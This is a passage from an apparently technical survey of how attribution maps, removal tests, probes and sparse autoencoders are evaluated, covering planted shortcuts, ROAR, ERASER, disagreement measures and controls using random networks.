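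Some benchmarks settle the dispute by defining which pixels are correct. *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026) describes one that plants shapes in noisy pictures and counts only the shapes' pixels as correct. If the noise in neighbouring pixels is correlated, a model can use the background next to a shape to remove noise from the shape. A map that accurately highlighted that background would lose points. According to the paper, methods should do worse on such backgrounds than on uncorrelated noise, but a lower score would not show that their explanations of the model were wrong.

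### Planted signals and false alarms

Adebayo and co-workers planted shortcuts in the data in two studies. In one, *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) trained a network on birds pasted onto a sky and dogs pasted onto a bamboo forest. The network was 97% accurate on backgrounds with no animal in them, so it had learned to rely on the background. The researchers tested 15 attribution methods and concluded that the maps did identify the background.

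The evidence for this conclusion is weaker than it looks. When they compared the maps with a mask that assigned all the attribution to the background, the SSIM was between 0.44 and 0.70 for 13 methods and below 0.1 for the other two. When they weighted the mask by each method's own map of the background without the animal, the SSIM rose to between 0.78 and 0.98, but this partly compares the method with itself. An edge detector would probably also get a high SSIM, since it finds the same background edges with or without an animal in front. They also did not check whether the background scored lower for a network that had not learned the shortcut.

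Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, added that comparison. They planted a signal (a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background) in one class of X-rays or dog pictures. They also measured how the output responded to the signal, which Clark and colleagues did not do for individual pictures. They added the signal to pictures that the network had assigned to other classes and counted how many switched to the class with the planted signal. More than 85% switched in the networks that relied on the signal, and fewer than 10% in the normal ones.

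They then compared the maps of tagged pictures with an ideal map that highlighted only the tag. The table gives the SSIM for networks that estimated age from hand X-rays and for networks that recognised dog breeds.

| Method | Hand X-rays, network relies on tag | Hand X-rays, normal network | Dogs, network relies on tag | Dogs, normal network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
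| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

On the X-rays, every method highlighted the tag more when the network relied on it. On the dog pictures, the differences were small, and the gradient maps matched the ideal more closely for the normal network. Guided Backpropagation was best at highlighting the tag when the network relied on it, but on the X-rays it also produced the most false alarms. All the methods did poorly at revealing reliance on the blurred background.

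These results support Clark and colleagues' main point and partly answer the objection that the networks may have reacted to the watermark. In the normal networks, the tag seldom changed the predicted class but still stood out on the maps. But it could have changed the logits without changing the class, so some of the importance the maps gave it may have been accurate.

Adebayo and colleagues also tested whether a shortcut could be detected from pictures that did not contain it. They compared the maps of normal and shortcut networks on clean pictures, and took similar maps to mean that a user would not notice the shortcut. For the three gradient methods, the SSIM was only between 0.32 and 0.42, so the maps differed. But the maps of two separately trained normal networks might differ just as much, especially if their gradients are noisy, and a user would not know that the difference came from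 a tag.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) challenges their pessimistic answer. It introduces a different score for detecting unknown signals, designed to be comparable across all types of explainer, and concludes that some explanations may be effective. The conclusion therefore depends partly on how researchers measure the difference between explanations, and a person would not always notice a difference that a program can measure.

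### What people concluded from the maps

In the 2020 study, 54 people played quality testers at a company that sold animal classifiers. They saw pictures, the model's predictions and attribution maps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model. For a normal model, the median ratings were 4 with gradients, 4 with SmoothGrad and 3 with integrated gradients. For a model that relied on the background, the medians were 2, 2 and 3, respectively.

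People became more doubtful with two of the three methods. Most said that the maps had not highlighted the part of the picture they expected, but some still recommended the model. They were more decisive about a model trained on wrong labels, with medians of 1, 2 and 1, but they overwhelmingly based that judgment on its predictions.

The 2022 study had 200 participants and a control group that saw only predictions. The researchers told only some participants about possible spurious signals. Besides SmoothGrad, they tested TCAV, which measures how strongly a model depends on a concept chosen by the user, and a method that lists the most influential training examples. The table gives the median ratings.

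| Explanation | Not told, normal model | Not told, shortcut model | Told, normal model | Told, shortcut model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

SmoothGrad lowered the median rating of the shortcut model from 4 to 3, even for people who had not been warned. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and Adebayo and colleagues did not count it as a rejection. Participants rejected the model only when they had been warned and shown TCAV scores. TCAV had an advantage because its user names the suspected concept and gets a score for it.

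Adebayo and colleagues recommend that someone who already suspects a model of relying on a visible signal compute the map for an input that contains the signal and for the class it is tied to. They got false alarms in their experiments, so this is not enough to confirm the suspicion. A more direct test is to remove the signal and run the model again, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did.

### Newer tests

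Several tests from 2025 and 2026 are more favourable to attribution. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a textbook, plants a white square in the corner of the automobile pictures. The trained network was 98% accurate with the square and 63% accurate without it. The highest score fell on the square in 96% of gradient maps and all Grad-CAM maps. With the square removed, the highest score still fell in the empty corner in 56% of gradient maps and 92% of Grad-CAM maps.

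Highlighting an empty corner can be correct, because a missing square is evidence against "automobile". The methods that Clark and colleagues tested hardly highlighted the empty spot, even though their watermark also always appeared in the same place. This suggests that the earlier result may not apply to every method, though the experiments differ in their pictures, networks and measures.

*Which Modality Decides?* (2026) reports another success, with classifiers that take both a picture and a text. Its method estimates how much of a prediction comes from the picture, the text and the interaction between them. In a set of chest X-rays with written reports, a planted hospital mark changed the dominant source from the text (71.7%) to the picture (77.7%). The method flagged every picture shortcut and 73.8% of text shortcuts, with no false alarms. With a looser threshold, it flagged 81% of text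 shortcuts, but also 4% to 7% of inputs without a shortcut.

This is an easier task than finding a few pixels, because the method only has to identify which of two inputs is responsible. The false-alarm test used inputs without the shortcut, so it did not check whether the method would credit the hospital mark in a model that ignored it, the case in which the maps failed in Adebayo and colleagues' study.

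*Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers* (2026) did include models that had not learned a shortcut. The researchers planted five misleading correlations in sound recordings, and the models learned four of them. The researchers then searched for sounds that recurred in the explanations of many recordings. This method clearly identified three of the four shortcuts, but described the fourth, wind, only as a continuous sound. It raised no false alarms for the models without shortcuts. Five correlations are too few to estimate an error rate, but combining many explanations seems more promising than inspecting one map. The groups of maps that revealed the aeroplane padding are an earlier example of this approach.

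A stronger design varies how often the mark appears in training. A method that highlights the mark only because it stands out should give it about the same score at every level. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) added a patch to a growing share of the dog pictures used in training, then tested the network on ships with the same patch. As the patch became more common in training, the network misclassified more of the ships as dogs, and the paper's method, which traces a prediction back to regions of the training pictures, placed more of its highest scores on the patch. *Hide and Seek* (2026) uses eleven levels, from 0% to 100%, and checks whether the scores for real concepts fall as the network relies more on a planted block of colour.

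Nearly all these marks are easy to see. Clark and colleagues call for planted features that blend into the picture, so that a method can't succeed just by highlighting whatever stands out. Real shortcuts can also be invisible to people. Achara, Puvol-Antón and Hammers (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*, note that networks can predict a person's sex from a brain scan, while clinicians generally can't identify the features that reveal it. Even a perfectly accurate map of such a scan might mean nothing to a clinician, so Achara and colleagues propose detecting shortcuts from statistics over many maps rather than from individual maps.

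## Tests on ordinary models: removing features and comparing methods

Most models in use have no planted feature, so nobody knows in advance what a correct attribution map would look like. Researchers can still remove the features that a method scores highest and measure how far the model's output falls. They can also apply several methods to the same prediction and compare the maps.

### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

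Most later removal tests follow the one by Samek and colleagues, who replaced blocks of a photograph in order of their attribution scores. They filled the blocks with uniformly random values so that a region would count as relevant only if arbitrary changes to it lowered the class score.

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, adapted the idea to text. ERASER is a benchmark of seven text datasets in which people have marked the passages that support each label. If *m*(*x*) is the probability that the model gives to its predicted class for text *x*, and *r* is the set of words an explanation selects, the two scores are

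comprehensiveness = *m*(*x*) − *m*(*x* without *r*)

sufficiency = *m*(*x*) − *m*(*r* alone)

Suppose the probability is 0.9 for the full text, 0.3 without the selected words and 0.85 for those words alone. Comprehensiveness is then 0.6 and sufficiency is 0.05. A good explanation has high comprehensiveness and, despite the name, low sufficiency. Attribution methods score every word instead of selecting a few, so DeYoung and colleagues take the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words in turn and average the results.

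The table shows both scores for two of the datasets. Attention refers to the weights a language model uses to mix information from different words.

| Ranking of words | Film reviews, comprehensiveness | Film reviews, sufficiency | Fact-checking, comprehensiveness | Fact-checking, sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.129 | 0.097 | 0.037 | 0.122 |
| Gradient | 0.142 | 0.112 | 0.059 | 0.136 |
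| LIME | 0.187 | 0.093 | 0.212 | 0.014 |
| Random | 0.058 | 0.330 | 0.034 | 0.122 |

LIME did best on both datasets, but it had an advantage because it computes its scores by deleting words and recording the output, which is almost what the test does. The gradient was at the same disadvantage as in Samek and colleagues' test, because both tests made large changes to the input.

In the film reviews, attention agreed best with the passages people had marked, but LIME had better faithfulness scores.

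### Damaged inputs and retraining

A text with half its words missing is unlike the texts the model learned from, so the output may fall for that reason alone. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large this effect can be. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each ImageNet photograph with the average colour. A ResNet-50 that was 76.68% accurate on intact photographs was 0.5% accurate on the damaged ones, but a new network trained on damaged photographs reached 63.53%. So most of the information needed to classify the pictures was still there, and the first network failed mainly because it had not been trained on such pictures.

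Their remedy, ROAR (remove and retrain), ranks the pixels of every training and test picture by an attribution method's scores and replaces the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% with the average colour. It then trains new networks from scratch on the altered pictures. The lower their accuracy, the better the attribution method is supposed to be. Hooker and colleagues tested 18 rankings on three datasets. This required 540 altered datasets, and they trained five networks on each.

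The table gives the accuracy, in percent, after removing 90% of the pixels. The last two methods compute gradients for several noisy copies of a picture. SmoothGrad-Squared averages the squared gradients, and VarGrad takes the variance of the gradients.

| Ranking of pixels | Birdsnap | Food 101 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 66.65 | 84.54 | 76.68 |
| Random | 38.12 | 68.37 | 63.53 |
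| Edge detector | 44.33 | 69.58 | 65.94 |
| Gradient | 56.08 | 78.36 | 66.75 |
| Integrated gradients | 60.30 | 80.87 | 68.20 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 59.76 | 75.69 | 70.38 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 12.40 | 8.34 | 11.09 |
| VarGrad | 9.23 | 15.69 | 10.41 |

The gradient, integrated gradients and Guided Backpropagation all did worse than random guessing, and ordinary SmoothGrad did no better. On Food 101, networks still reached 83.14% accuracy after losing the 90% of pixels that SmoothGrad ranked highest.

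Part of this poor performance comes from how Hooker and colleagues ranked the pixels. They used signed scores, so pixels with large negative scores came last, although these may matter to the model as much as pixels with large positive scores. When they squared the scores first to remove the sign, all three basic methods did slightly better than random rather than worse. A user who looks only at the size of the scores would therefore get somewhat better results than the signed ranking gives.

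### What retraining hides

ROAR has a cost that an artificial example in the same paper makes clear. Each data point has 16 features:

*x* = *az*/10 + *dη* + *ε*/10

Here *z* is the signal, and the label depends only on whether *z* is positive. *η* is noise shared by all the features, and *ε* is separate noise in each one. The vector *a* is nonzero for only four features, so the other twelve contain no signal. Hooker and colleagues removed those twelve first, following what they regarded as the worst possible ranking. A linear model's accuracy soon fell without retraining, but with retraining it did not fall until 75% of the features were gone and they began removing the informative ones.

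They took this as proof that retraining corrects a false alarm. But the original model used the twelve deleted features as suppressors. These features reveal the disturbance, which the model can subtract from the other four. Deleting them breaks a calculation the model performs. Retraining hides the damage because the new model learns to cancel the disturbance using only the four remaining features.

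ROAR measures how much information about the label is lost when features are removed, which can differ from how much the original model relied on them. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained network is a different model. They also note that if several features carry the same information, accuracy may not fall until all of them are removed, so they test several levels of removal.

### Rewards for the shape of a map

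A map's ROAR score can also improve without the map giving more information about the model. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, prove this with two coin flips as the features and the first flip as the label. Suppose a map highlights whichever coin a model uses. When that is the second coin, removing it leaves the label easy to predict. A map that always highlights the first coin gets a better ROAR score, because removing that coin always destroys the information about the label, but this map doesn't depend on the model.

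The same thing happens with photographs. Song and colleagues removed 90% of each picture in a set of bird photographs, without using a model to choose what to remove. Retrained networks were still 62.0% accurate after they removed random pixels, but only 5.3% accurate after they removed a single random rectangle. A network can infer scattered missing pixels from their neighbours, but a rectangle can remove the whole bird.

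They then blurred attribution maps before using them to choose pixels. Blurring a map can't add information about the model, because it doesn't use the model. Yet one kind of blurring improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons, and another in 74. With ROAD, a variant of ROAR designed to reduce such confounds, the counts were 78 and 76 of 81. Some of the improvements were small, and the results for Grad-CAM, whose maps are already coarse, were inconclusive. Among the unblurred maps, smoothness accounted for 82% to 95% of the variation in accuracy, depending on the dataset and the share of pixels removed.

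This casts doubt on the success of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad. Hooker and colleagues noticed that these two tended to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed pixels scattered across the picture. Removing a random rectangle from Song and colleagues' bird pictures works about as well as the best methods did on Birdsnap, another bird dataset, where the lowest accuracy was 5.2%. The comparison is rough because the datasets and training differ, and the two methods may still have found what the networks used. A fairer test would compare each method with random regions of the same shape and size.

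### When removal and scrambling disagree

The results of removal tests also conflict with those of experiments that scramble a model's weights. Binder and colleagues ran both kinds of test on three classifiers, using 1,000 ImageNet photographs. For the removal test, they divided each photograph into squares 8 or 15 pixels wide. They took the 30 squares whose average scores were highest and replaced them, one after another, with the same squares from a blurred copy. They chose blurring because it preserves the colours and looks less unnatural than random pixels. They did not retrain the networks.

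Removing the features chosen by Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP lowered the predicted probability much more than removing those chosen by the gradient, gradient times input or integrated gradients. The order was reversed under scrambling.

Binder and colleagues attribute the conflict to the scrambling test. Its use of SSIM gives noisy maps an advantage, and part of a good map should stay the same after scrambling. Noise may also hurt the gradient methods in the removal test, since positive and negative scores partly cancel when averaged over a square.

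But both results can also be right, because they concern different parts of the explanation. Guided Backpropagation copies the parts of a picture that the early filters respond to. In a photograph of a single object, these usually include the object, and blurring the object lowers the probability of almost any class the network might have chosen. A method can therefore do well on a blurring test without using the last layer, which Sixt and colleagues scrambled without changing the Guided Backpropagation map.

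Blurring probably also helps methods that highlight edges, because they tend to pick the squares that blurring changes most. It hardly changes a smooth lake but wipes out the texture of a fish.

Testing a photograph of a cat and a dog would distinguish between these explanations. Removing squares in the order the "cat" map ranks them should lower the cat's score more than the dog's, and using the "dog" map should lower the dog's score more. A method that produces the same map for both animals gives the same removal order, so it can't pass both tests.

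Hooker and colleagues' retraining results are inconclusive. With 90% of the pixels removed, Guided Backpropagation did better than the plain gradient on Food 101 but worse on Birdsnap and ImageNet. Binder and colleagues also concede that removal tests are imperfect, because removing pixels makes the picture partly implausible and different ways of replacing them give different measurements.

### Removal tests on large language models

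For language models, some researchers have replaced outright deletion with a softer test. To measure sufficiency, they keep each word with a probability equal to its score and replace the vectors of the dropped words with zeros. To measure comprehensiveness, they keep each word with a probability of one minus its score. Both results depend on how far the model's probabilities for the next word move. Unlike in ERASER, a high soft sufficiency score is good.

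Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found that a method's sufficiency can improve in this test just because it gives higher scores overall, since the test then keeps more words. Suppose one method scores two words 0.8 and 0.4, and another scores them 0.64 and 0.16. Both rank the words in the same order, but the test keeps 1.2 words on average with the first method's scores and 0.8 with the second's.

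Huang and Chan correct for this by raising each method's scores to a power *α*, chosen so that

(1/*m*) Σᵢ *s*ᵢ^*α* = *π*

where *m* is the number of words, *s*ᵢ is the score of word *i* and *π* is the share of words to keep. They use the same *π* for every method and repeat the test for many values of it. The two methods in the example then get identical results, as they should.

The researchers ran the corrected test on Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, two openly available models. No method was consistently best on sufficiency, but a method they developed did well on comprehensiveness. The correction equalizes the amount of damage across methods, but the damaged text is still unnatural because a vector of zeros is unlike any word. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026), which tests six models on seven prompts, mentions a different workaround used by many programs, which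 is to replace a word with a neutral one instead of deleting it. This keeps the length of the text stable.

*Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) uses removal for a more practical purpose, to study why a language model produced one token (a word or part of a word) rather than another in 60 cases where its answer was wrong. Changing the tokens that LRP scored highest fixed every failure, with an average of 1.7 tokens changed for one version of LRP and 2.0 for the other. Changing the tokens that the gradient scored highest did not fix every case. Even if the altered text is odd, these results give someone debugging a model a useful short list of places to look. They are weaker evidence that those tokens caused the error, since a change to the input can flip a close decision in more than one way.

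### Measuring disagreement

Comparing methods on the same prediction avoids damaged inputs. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna and colleagues asked 25 data scientists what they meant by disagreement between explanations. Nearly all said that the raw scores of different methods were not comparable. They looked instead at which features ranked highest, in what order and with what sign.

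Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. The simplest is feature agreement, the share of features that appear in both methods' top *k*:

feature agreement = |top*ₖ*(*A*) ∩ top*ₖ*(*B*)| / *k*

Rank agreement counts only the shared features that have the same rank, sign agreement counts those with the same sign, and signed rank agreement counts those with both. The other two measures compare how the methods order a set of features the user chooses, using either rank correlation or the share of feature pairs that both methods put in the same order.

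Suppose one method's top three features for a loan decision are income (+), debt (−) and age (+), and another's are debt (−), income (−) and savings (+). Two of the three features appear in both lists, so feature agreement is 2/3. Only debt has the same sign in both, so sign agreement is 1/3. No feature has the same rank in both, so the remaining two top-*k* measures are zero.

Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on four datasets and eight models. One dataset, COMPAS, describes criminal defendants by seven features. Feature agreement on COMPAS was higher than most of the other measures, partly because they compared the top five of the seven features. Any two sets of five must share at least three, so the measure can't fall below 0.6, and two random sets would average about 0.71.

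On COMPAS, the gradient agreed closely with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed closely with integrated gradients, but the two pairs disagreed with each other. This fits Sarpong and Commey's view of disagreement, because the first pair measures slopes and the second measures contributions.

The methods disagreed severely on news texts, where fewer than 10% of the top 11 words matched in rank for most pairs of methods. On photographs, agreement depended on the size of the features. LIME and the version of SHAP that also fits a linear model had a rank correlation of 0.90 when both scored patches, while the correlation between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad was 0.001 when both scored single pixels.

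The figure of 0.90 is weak evidence that LIME and SHAP are right. They share most of their procedure, which is to remove patches and fit a linear model to the results, so they could make the same errors. Similarly, all methods that multiply by the pixel value assign a black pixel no importance, whatever the model does with it.

### Different questions about generated text

Language models that write long answers add another source of disagreement, because their own earlier words become part of the input. If a model has written "The capital of France is", an attribution for the next word, "Paris", may give most of the credit to "France" in its own text. A user who wants to know which part of the prompt mattered would learn little from this. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) uses the term "self-attribution fallacy" for reading such scores as an answer to a question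 about the prompt. It argues for judging a method only together with the question it is meant to answer.

The paper also tested integrated gradients on a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many subnetworks. The scores fell far short of completeness when the model could change its choice of subnetworks along the path from baseline to input. The output can jump when that choice changes, and gradients do not capture jumps. Holding the choice fixed brought the total much closer to the right value, but the scores explain only how the input affects the output given those subnetworks, not how it affects which subnetworks the model uses.

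### Models trained on random labels

Disagreement between methods alone doesn't show which one is at fault. In *Explanation Bias is a Product*, Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025) created a setting in which any systematic preference would be suspicious. They made 20-token texts and labelled each at random, so neither a token's position nor its identity could help predict the label. One dataset mixed "the", "table" and full stops, another mixed full stops and commas, and a third arranged a fixed set of punctuation marks in random orders. Each had 8,000 training texts and 1,000 test texts.

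They trained two language models, BERT and the newer ModernBERT, on each dataset with ten random seeds. As expected, the models did no better than chance on new texts. The researchers then applied six methods: LIME, Partition SHAP, gradients, integrated gradients, and each of those last two multiplied by the input. They recorded only the top-scored token in each test text, which gave one distribution over the 20 positions and another over token types.

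They compared these distributions using the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. Writing *P* for a method's distribution, they defined three measures:

| Measure | Distance measured | What it is meant to capture |
|---|---|---|
| Bias-cons | Between *P* for one seed and *P* for another, averaged over all pairs of seeds | The effect of the random seed |
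| Bias-agg | Between *P* for all seeds together and a uniform distribution | The combined bias of model and method |
| Bias-attr | Between *P* for one method and *P* for each other method, averaged | Bias specific to the method |

Plain gradients had the highest Bias-attr for position in five of the six combinations of dataset and model:

| Dataset and model | Bias-attr, gradient | Bias-attr, highest other method | Bias-agg, gradient |
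|---|---|---|---|
| Words and full stops, BERT | 0.27 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| Words and full stops, ModernBERT | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| Full stops and commas, BERT | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.53 |
| Full stops and commas, ModernBERT | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.66 |
| Punctuation marks, BERT | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.44 |
| Punctuation marks, ModernBERT | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.05 |

For ModernBERT on full stops and commas, plain gradients strongly favoured the first token. Integrated gradients was more even across positions but favoured full stops over commas. Plain gradients also had the highest Bias-attr for token type in three of the six combinations.

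The model and the seed also mattered. ModernBERT had less position bias than BERT in 13 of 18 comparisons, and BERT had less bias towards particular tokens in 15 of 18. Kamp and colleagues describe this as a trade-off, but two models are too few to establish one. The distributions also differed between seeds by more than chance would produce, which shows that each trained model had its own pattern.

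### Is the odd one out wrong?

Since the methods explained the same models, the differences between their distributions must come from the methods. Kamp and colleagues also suggest that the method that differs most from the others is probably the most biased. For position, the method with the highest Bias-attr also had the highest Bias-agg in all six combinations. But if most methods are close to uniform, the one furthest from uniform will usually also be furthest from the rest, so the two measures are not independent evidence. Four of the six methods also rely on gradients, so agreement among a majority of the methods is not independent confirmation.

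The uniform distribution is a doubtful standard, too. Random labels guarantee that no position helps to predict the label, but a model at chance accuracy may still react more to the first token than to the tenth. Kamp and colleagues cite earlier work showing that language models often give the first tokens a lot of attention whatever those tokens are. If ModernBERT's output is most sensitive to small changes in the first token, the gradient map is correct, and the other methods differ because they measure something else. Changing one position at a time and measuring how much the output changes would help to test this.

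Kamp and colleagues computed sufficiency and comprehensiveness for the punctuation dataset. Every method scored between −0.07 and 0.01, so the scores didn't reveal the gradient's strong position bias in BERT. The researchers conclude that the two scores can't detect such biases in a model that has failed to learn its task.

The way Kamp and colleagues computed the scores may have contributed to this. They used the probability of the assigned label, which was random here, while DeYoung and colleagues use the probability of the class the model predicts. Suppose deleting a token lowers the probability of class 1 from 0.6 to 0.5 in two texts, one labelled 1 and the other labelled 0. The probability of the assigned label falls by 0.1 in the first text and rises by 0.1 in the second, so the average change is zero. If the ranking of tokens doesn't depend on the label, scores should be near zero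 even when individual deletions have large effects.

### Causal sentences in every order

In a second experiment, Kamp and colleagues trained BERT and ModernBERT to recognise texts that describe causes and effects. Each positive text consisted of three causal sentences, and each negative text of three sentences without causal relations. Every set of three appeared in all six orders, which gave 5,400 training texts and 600 test texts. Both models learned the task, with F1 scores above 0.98, where 1 is perfect.

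If one sentence contains the clearest causal signal, it appears in each position in two of the six orders. A model and method that respond only to content should therefore put the top-scored word in the first, second and third sentences equally often. For BERT, the top word fell slightly more often in the last sentence, especially in negative texts. Content can't explain this difference, but BERT may rely more on the last sentence, since any of the three sentences in a positive text could be enough for the right answer. Deleting the last sentence would not show whether it does, because the other two could still support the prediction.

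Results varied less between seeds than they had on random labels, with distances of 0.03 to 0.15, although agreement is easier with only three positions. LIME was the most consistent method. For BERT, it mostly selected causal verbs such as "produce" and "increases", while for ModernBERT, integrated gradients also selected punctuation and topic words such as "climate". The verbs are more plausible, but this is not evidence that LIME is more faithful.

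On positive texts, integrated gradients was the furthest from both the uniform distribution and the other methods for BERT, while Partition SHAP was the furthest for ModernBERT. The gradient's bias toward certain positions in the first experiment may therefore not carry over to models that have learned something. For ModernBERT, Partition SHAP was 0.11 from uniform and LIME only 0.01. Both methods work by removing words, so it is harder to explain this gap by saying they measure different things than it is when one method measures a slope and the other a contribution.

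## Explainers that are themselves trained

Most of the methods described so far compute their scores by a fixed rule. LIME was an early exception, since it fits a small linear model to each prediction. Many newer explainers learn from thousands or millions of examples before use. They usually explain a network's activations, which are the numbers the units in a layer produce for a given input, rather than the importance of pixels or words.

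A fixed rule can copy the outline of a bird into a map without containing any information about birds, but a trained explainer may contain a great deal. Its correct answers may come from the model's activations, from patterns the explainer learned in its own training, or from general knowledge it had before that training. Researchers therefore need a control that separates these sources.

### Probes and random labels

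A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property, such as a word's part of speech, from a language model's activations. A probe can be accurate even if the model has not learned grammar, because the activations usually reveal which word the model was processing, and a probe with enough capacity can memorise that "dog" is a noun.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can memorise. They gave each word in the vocabulary one of 45 part-of-speech tags at random and used that tag for every occurrence of the word. Since the random tags have nothing to do with grammar, a probe can predict them only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. They then defined

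selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

The table shows their results, in percent, for probes on the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018. Unless stated otherwise, hidden layers had 1,000 units.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Two hidden layers | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
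| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

Adding a hidden layer to the probe gained 0.1 points on the real tags and more than 21 points on the random ones, so the extra capacity went almost entirely to memorising. On a harder task, finding the word each word depends on grammatically, the probe with one hidden layer did slightly better on the random control (93.0%) than on the real task (92.3%).

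Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. The linear probe was 97.2% accurate on ELMo's first layer, 96.6% on its second and 96.3% on an untrained network, so the second layer seemed to add almost nothing. But its selectivity was 31.4, compared with 26.0 for the first layer and 20.6 for the untrained network. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is harder to read from the second layer, so a probe there has to rely more on information the model has computed from context.

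If that is right, selectivity measures the activations as well as the probe, which makes it harder to interpret. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports this problem with a method that prompts the language model for the tag instead of using a separate classifier. The method was 74.48% accurate on random tags, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on real ones. By that measure it was the least selective probe in the comparison, which contradicted the paper's other tests. The paper questions the assumption that accuracy on random tags comes from the probe alone, because if that were true, the probe should be able to learn random tags from any representation.

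*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. A rule that covers thousands of words takes few bits to send, while random tags take up to about 5.5 bits (log₂ 45) for each new word. The measure therefore penalises memorisation without requiring researchers to tune the probe's size.

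Researchers still use control tasks, adapted to the shortcut a probe might take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which internal states from a model's written reasoning will recover the answer when copied into another run. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. One of the paper's controls shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes at the main layers outperformed this control, by an average AUROC of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), control probes on a yes-or-no task scored between 49.8% and 50.2%, while the real probes scored at least 99.97%.

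Even a perfectly selective probe shows only that the activations contain the information. The model may never use it, and testing whether it does requires changing the activations and checking whether the output changes.

### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

A probe finds only the property its designer chose, while a sparse autoencoder learns candidate features that nobody specified in advance. It learns a large dictionary of directions and represents each activation vector as a combination of a few of them. Each dictionary entry, called a latent, is active on some words and silent on most. Training rewards accurate reconstruction but does not require the latents to make sense to people.

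A language model reads the passages that activate a latent most strongly and writes a description of what they have in common. In a test called fuzzing, a language model gets passages with certain words marked and judges from the description whether the latent was active on those words. If its judgments are accurate, the latent counts as interpretable.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) asked whether such scores depend on the model having learned anything. They used open Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and trained separate autoencoders on five versions of each model.

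| Version | What differs from the ordinary trained model |
|---|---|
| Trained | Nothing |
| Initial | The weights are those from before training |
| Randomised | Every weight matrix is noise with the original mean and variance |
| Randomised except embeddings | The same, but the vectors that stand for words are kept |
| Noise control | Each occurrence of a word gets a new random vector |

For each autoencoder, they scored 100 randomly chosen latents. In the largest model, the fuzzing scores of the trained version and the three versions with random weights overlapped, while the noise control stayed near chance. On measures of reconstruction quality, the random networks were also generally closer to the trained one than to the control. In the smallest models, fuzzing distinguished the trained network from the random ones somewhat better, because latents from the random networks scored relatively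 low.

Automatic descriptions of latents can be misleading. In a fully randomised network, one latent's strongest examples were "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark", so it was responding to the token "Stark". Its automatic description was "individuals or entities possessing or having authority over something". Anyone who read only that description would think the untrained network had a concept of authority.

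Heap and colleagues did find a measure that separated the networks, the entropy of a latent's activity over different tokens. It is zero for a latent that responds only to "tasks" and higher for one that responds to many tokens. Entropy rose in later layers of the trained models but tended to stay low in the random networks. High entropy alone doesn't identify a trained model, because the noise control had it too. But only the trained models had latents with both high entropy and a high fuzzing score, meaning that one description fitted many different words.

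The result is easy to overstate, because a random network still gives the same word similar activations each time, and the autoencoder may be correctly describing what little the network does. Heap and colleagues raise this possibility, and their experiments with artificial data and word vectors suggest that random networks can preserve, or even strengthen, the sparse structure of their input. Similarly, the gradient of a single random filter traces real edges that the network never learned to detect.

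Heap and colleagues also cite two earlier studies with the opposite result. One found that automatic scores clearly separated trained single-layer transformers from random ones, which fits the larger gap in small Pythia models. The other found much more meaningful structure in trained chess models than in random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that language differs from chess because its concepts already appear sparsely in the input, as individual rare words, whereas a chess concept such as a knight fork may not. They argue that a high average score isn't evidence that autoencoders find something extra in trained models, but they don't claim that autoencoders find nothing extra.

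### Descriptions written by another language model

The risk that an explanation comes from the explainer rather than the target model is greatest when the explainer is a language model that receives the target's activations and describes them in words. Its own training may have given it most of the same information as the target, so it can produce a correct answer without using the activations.

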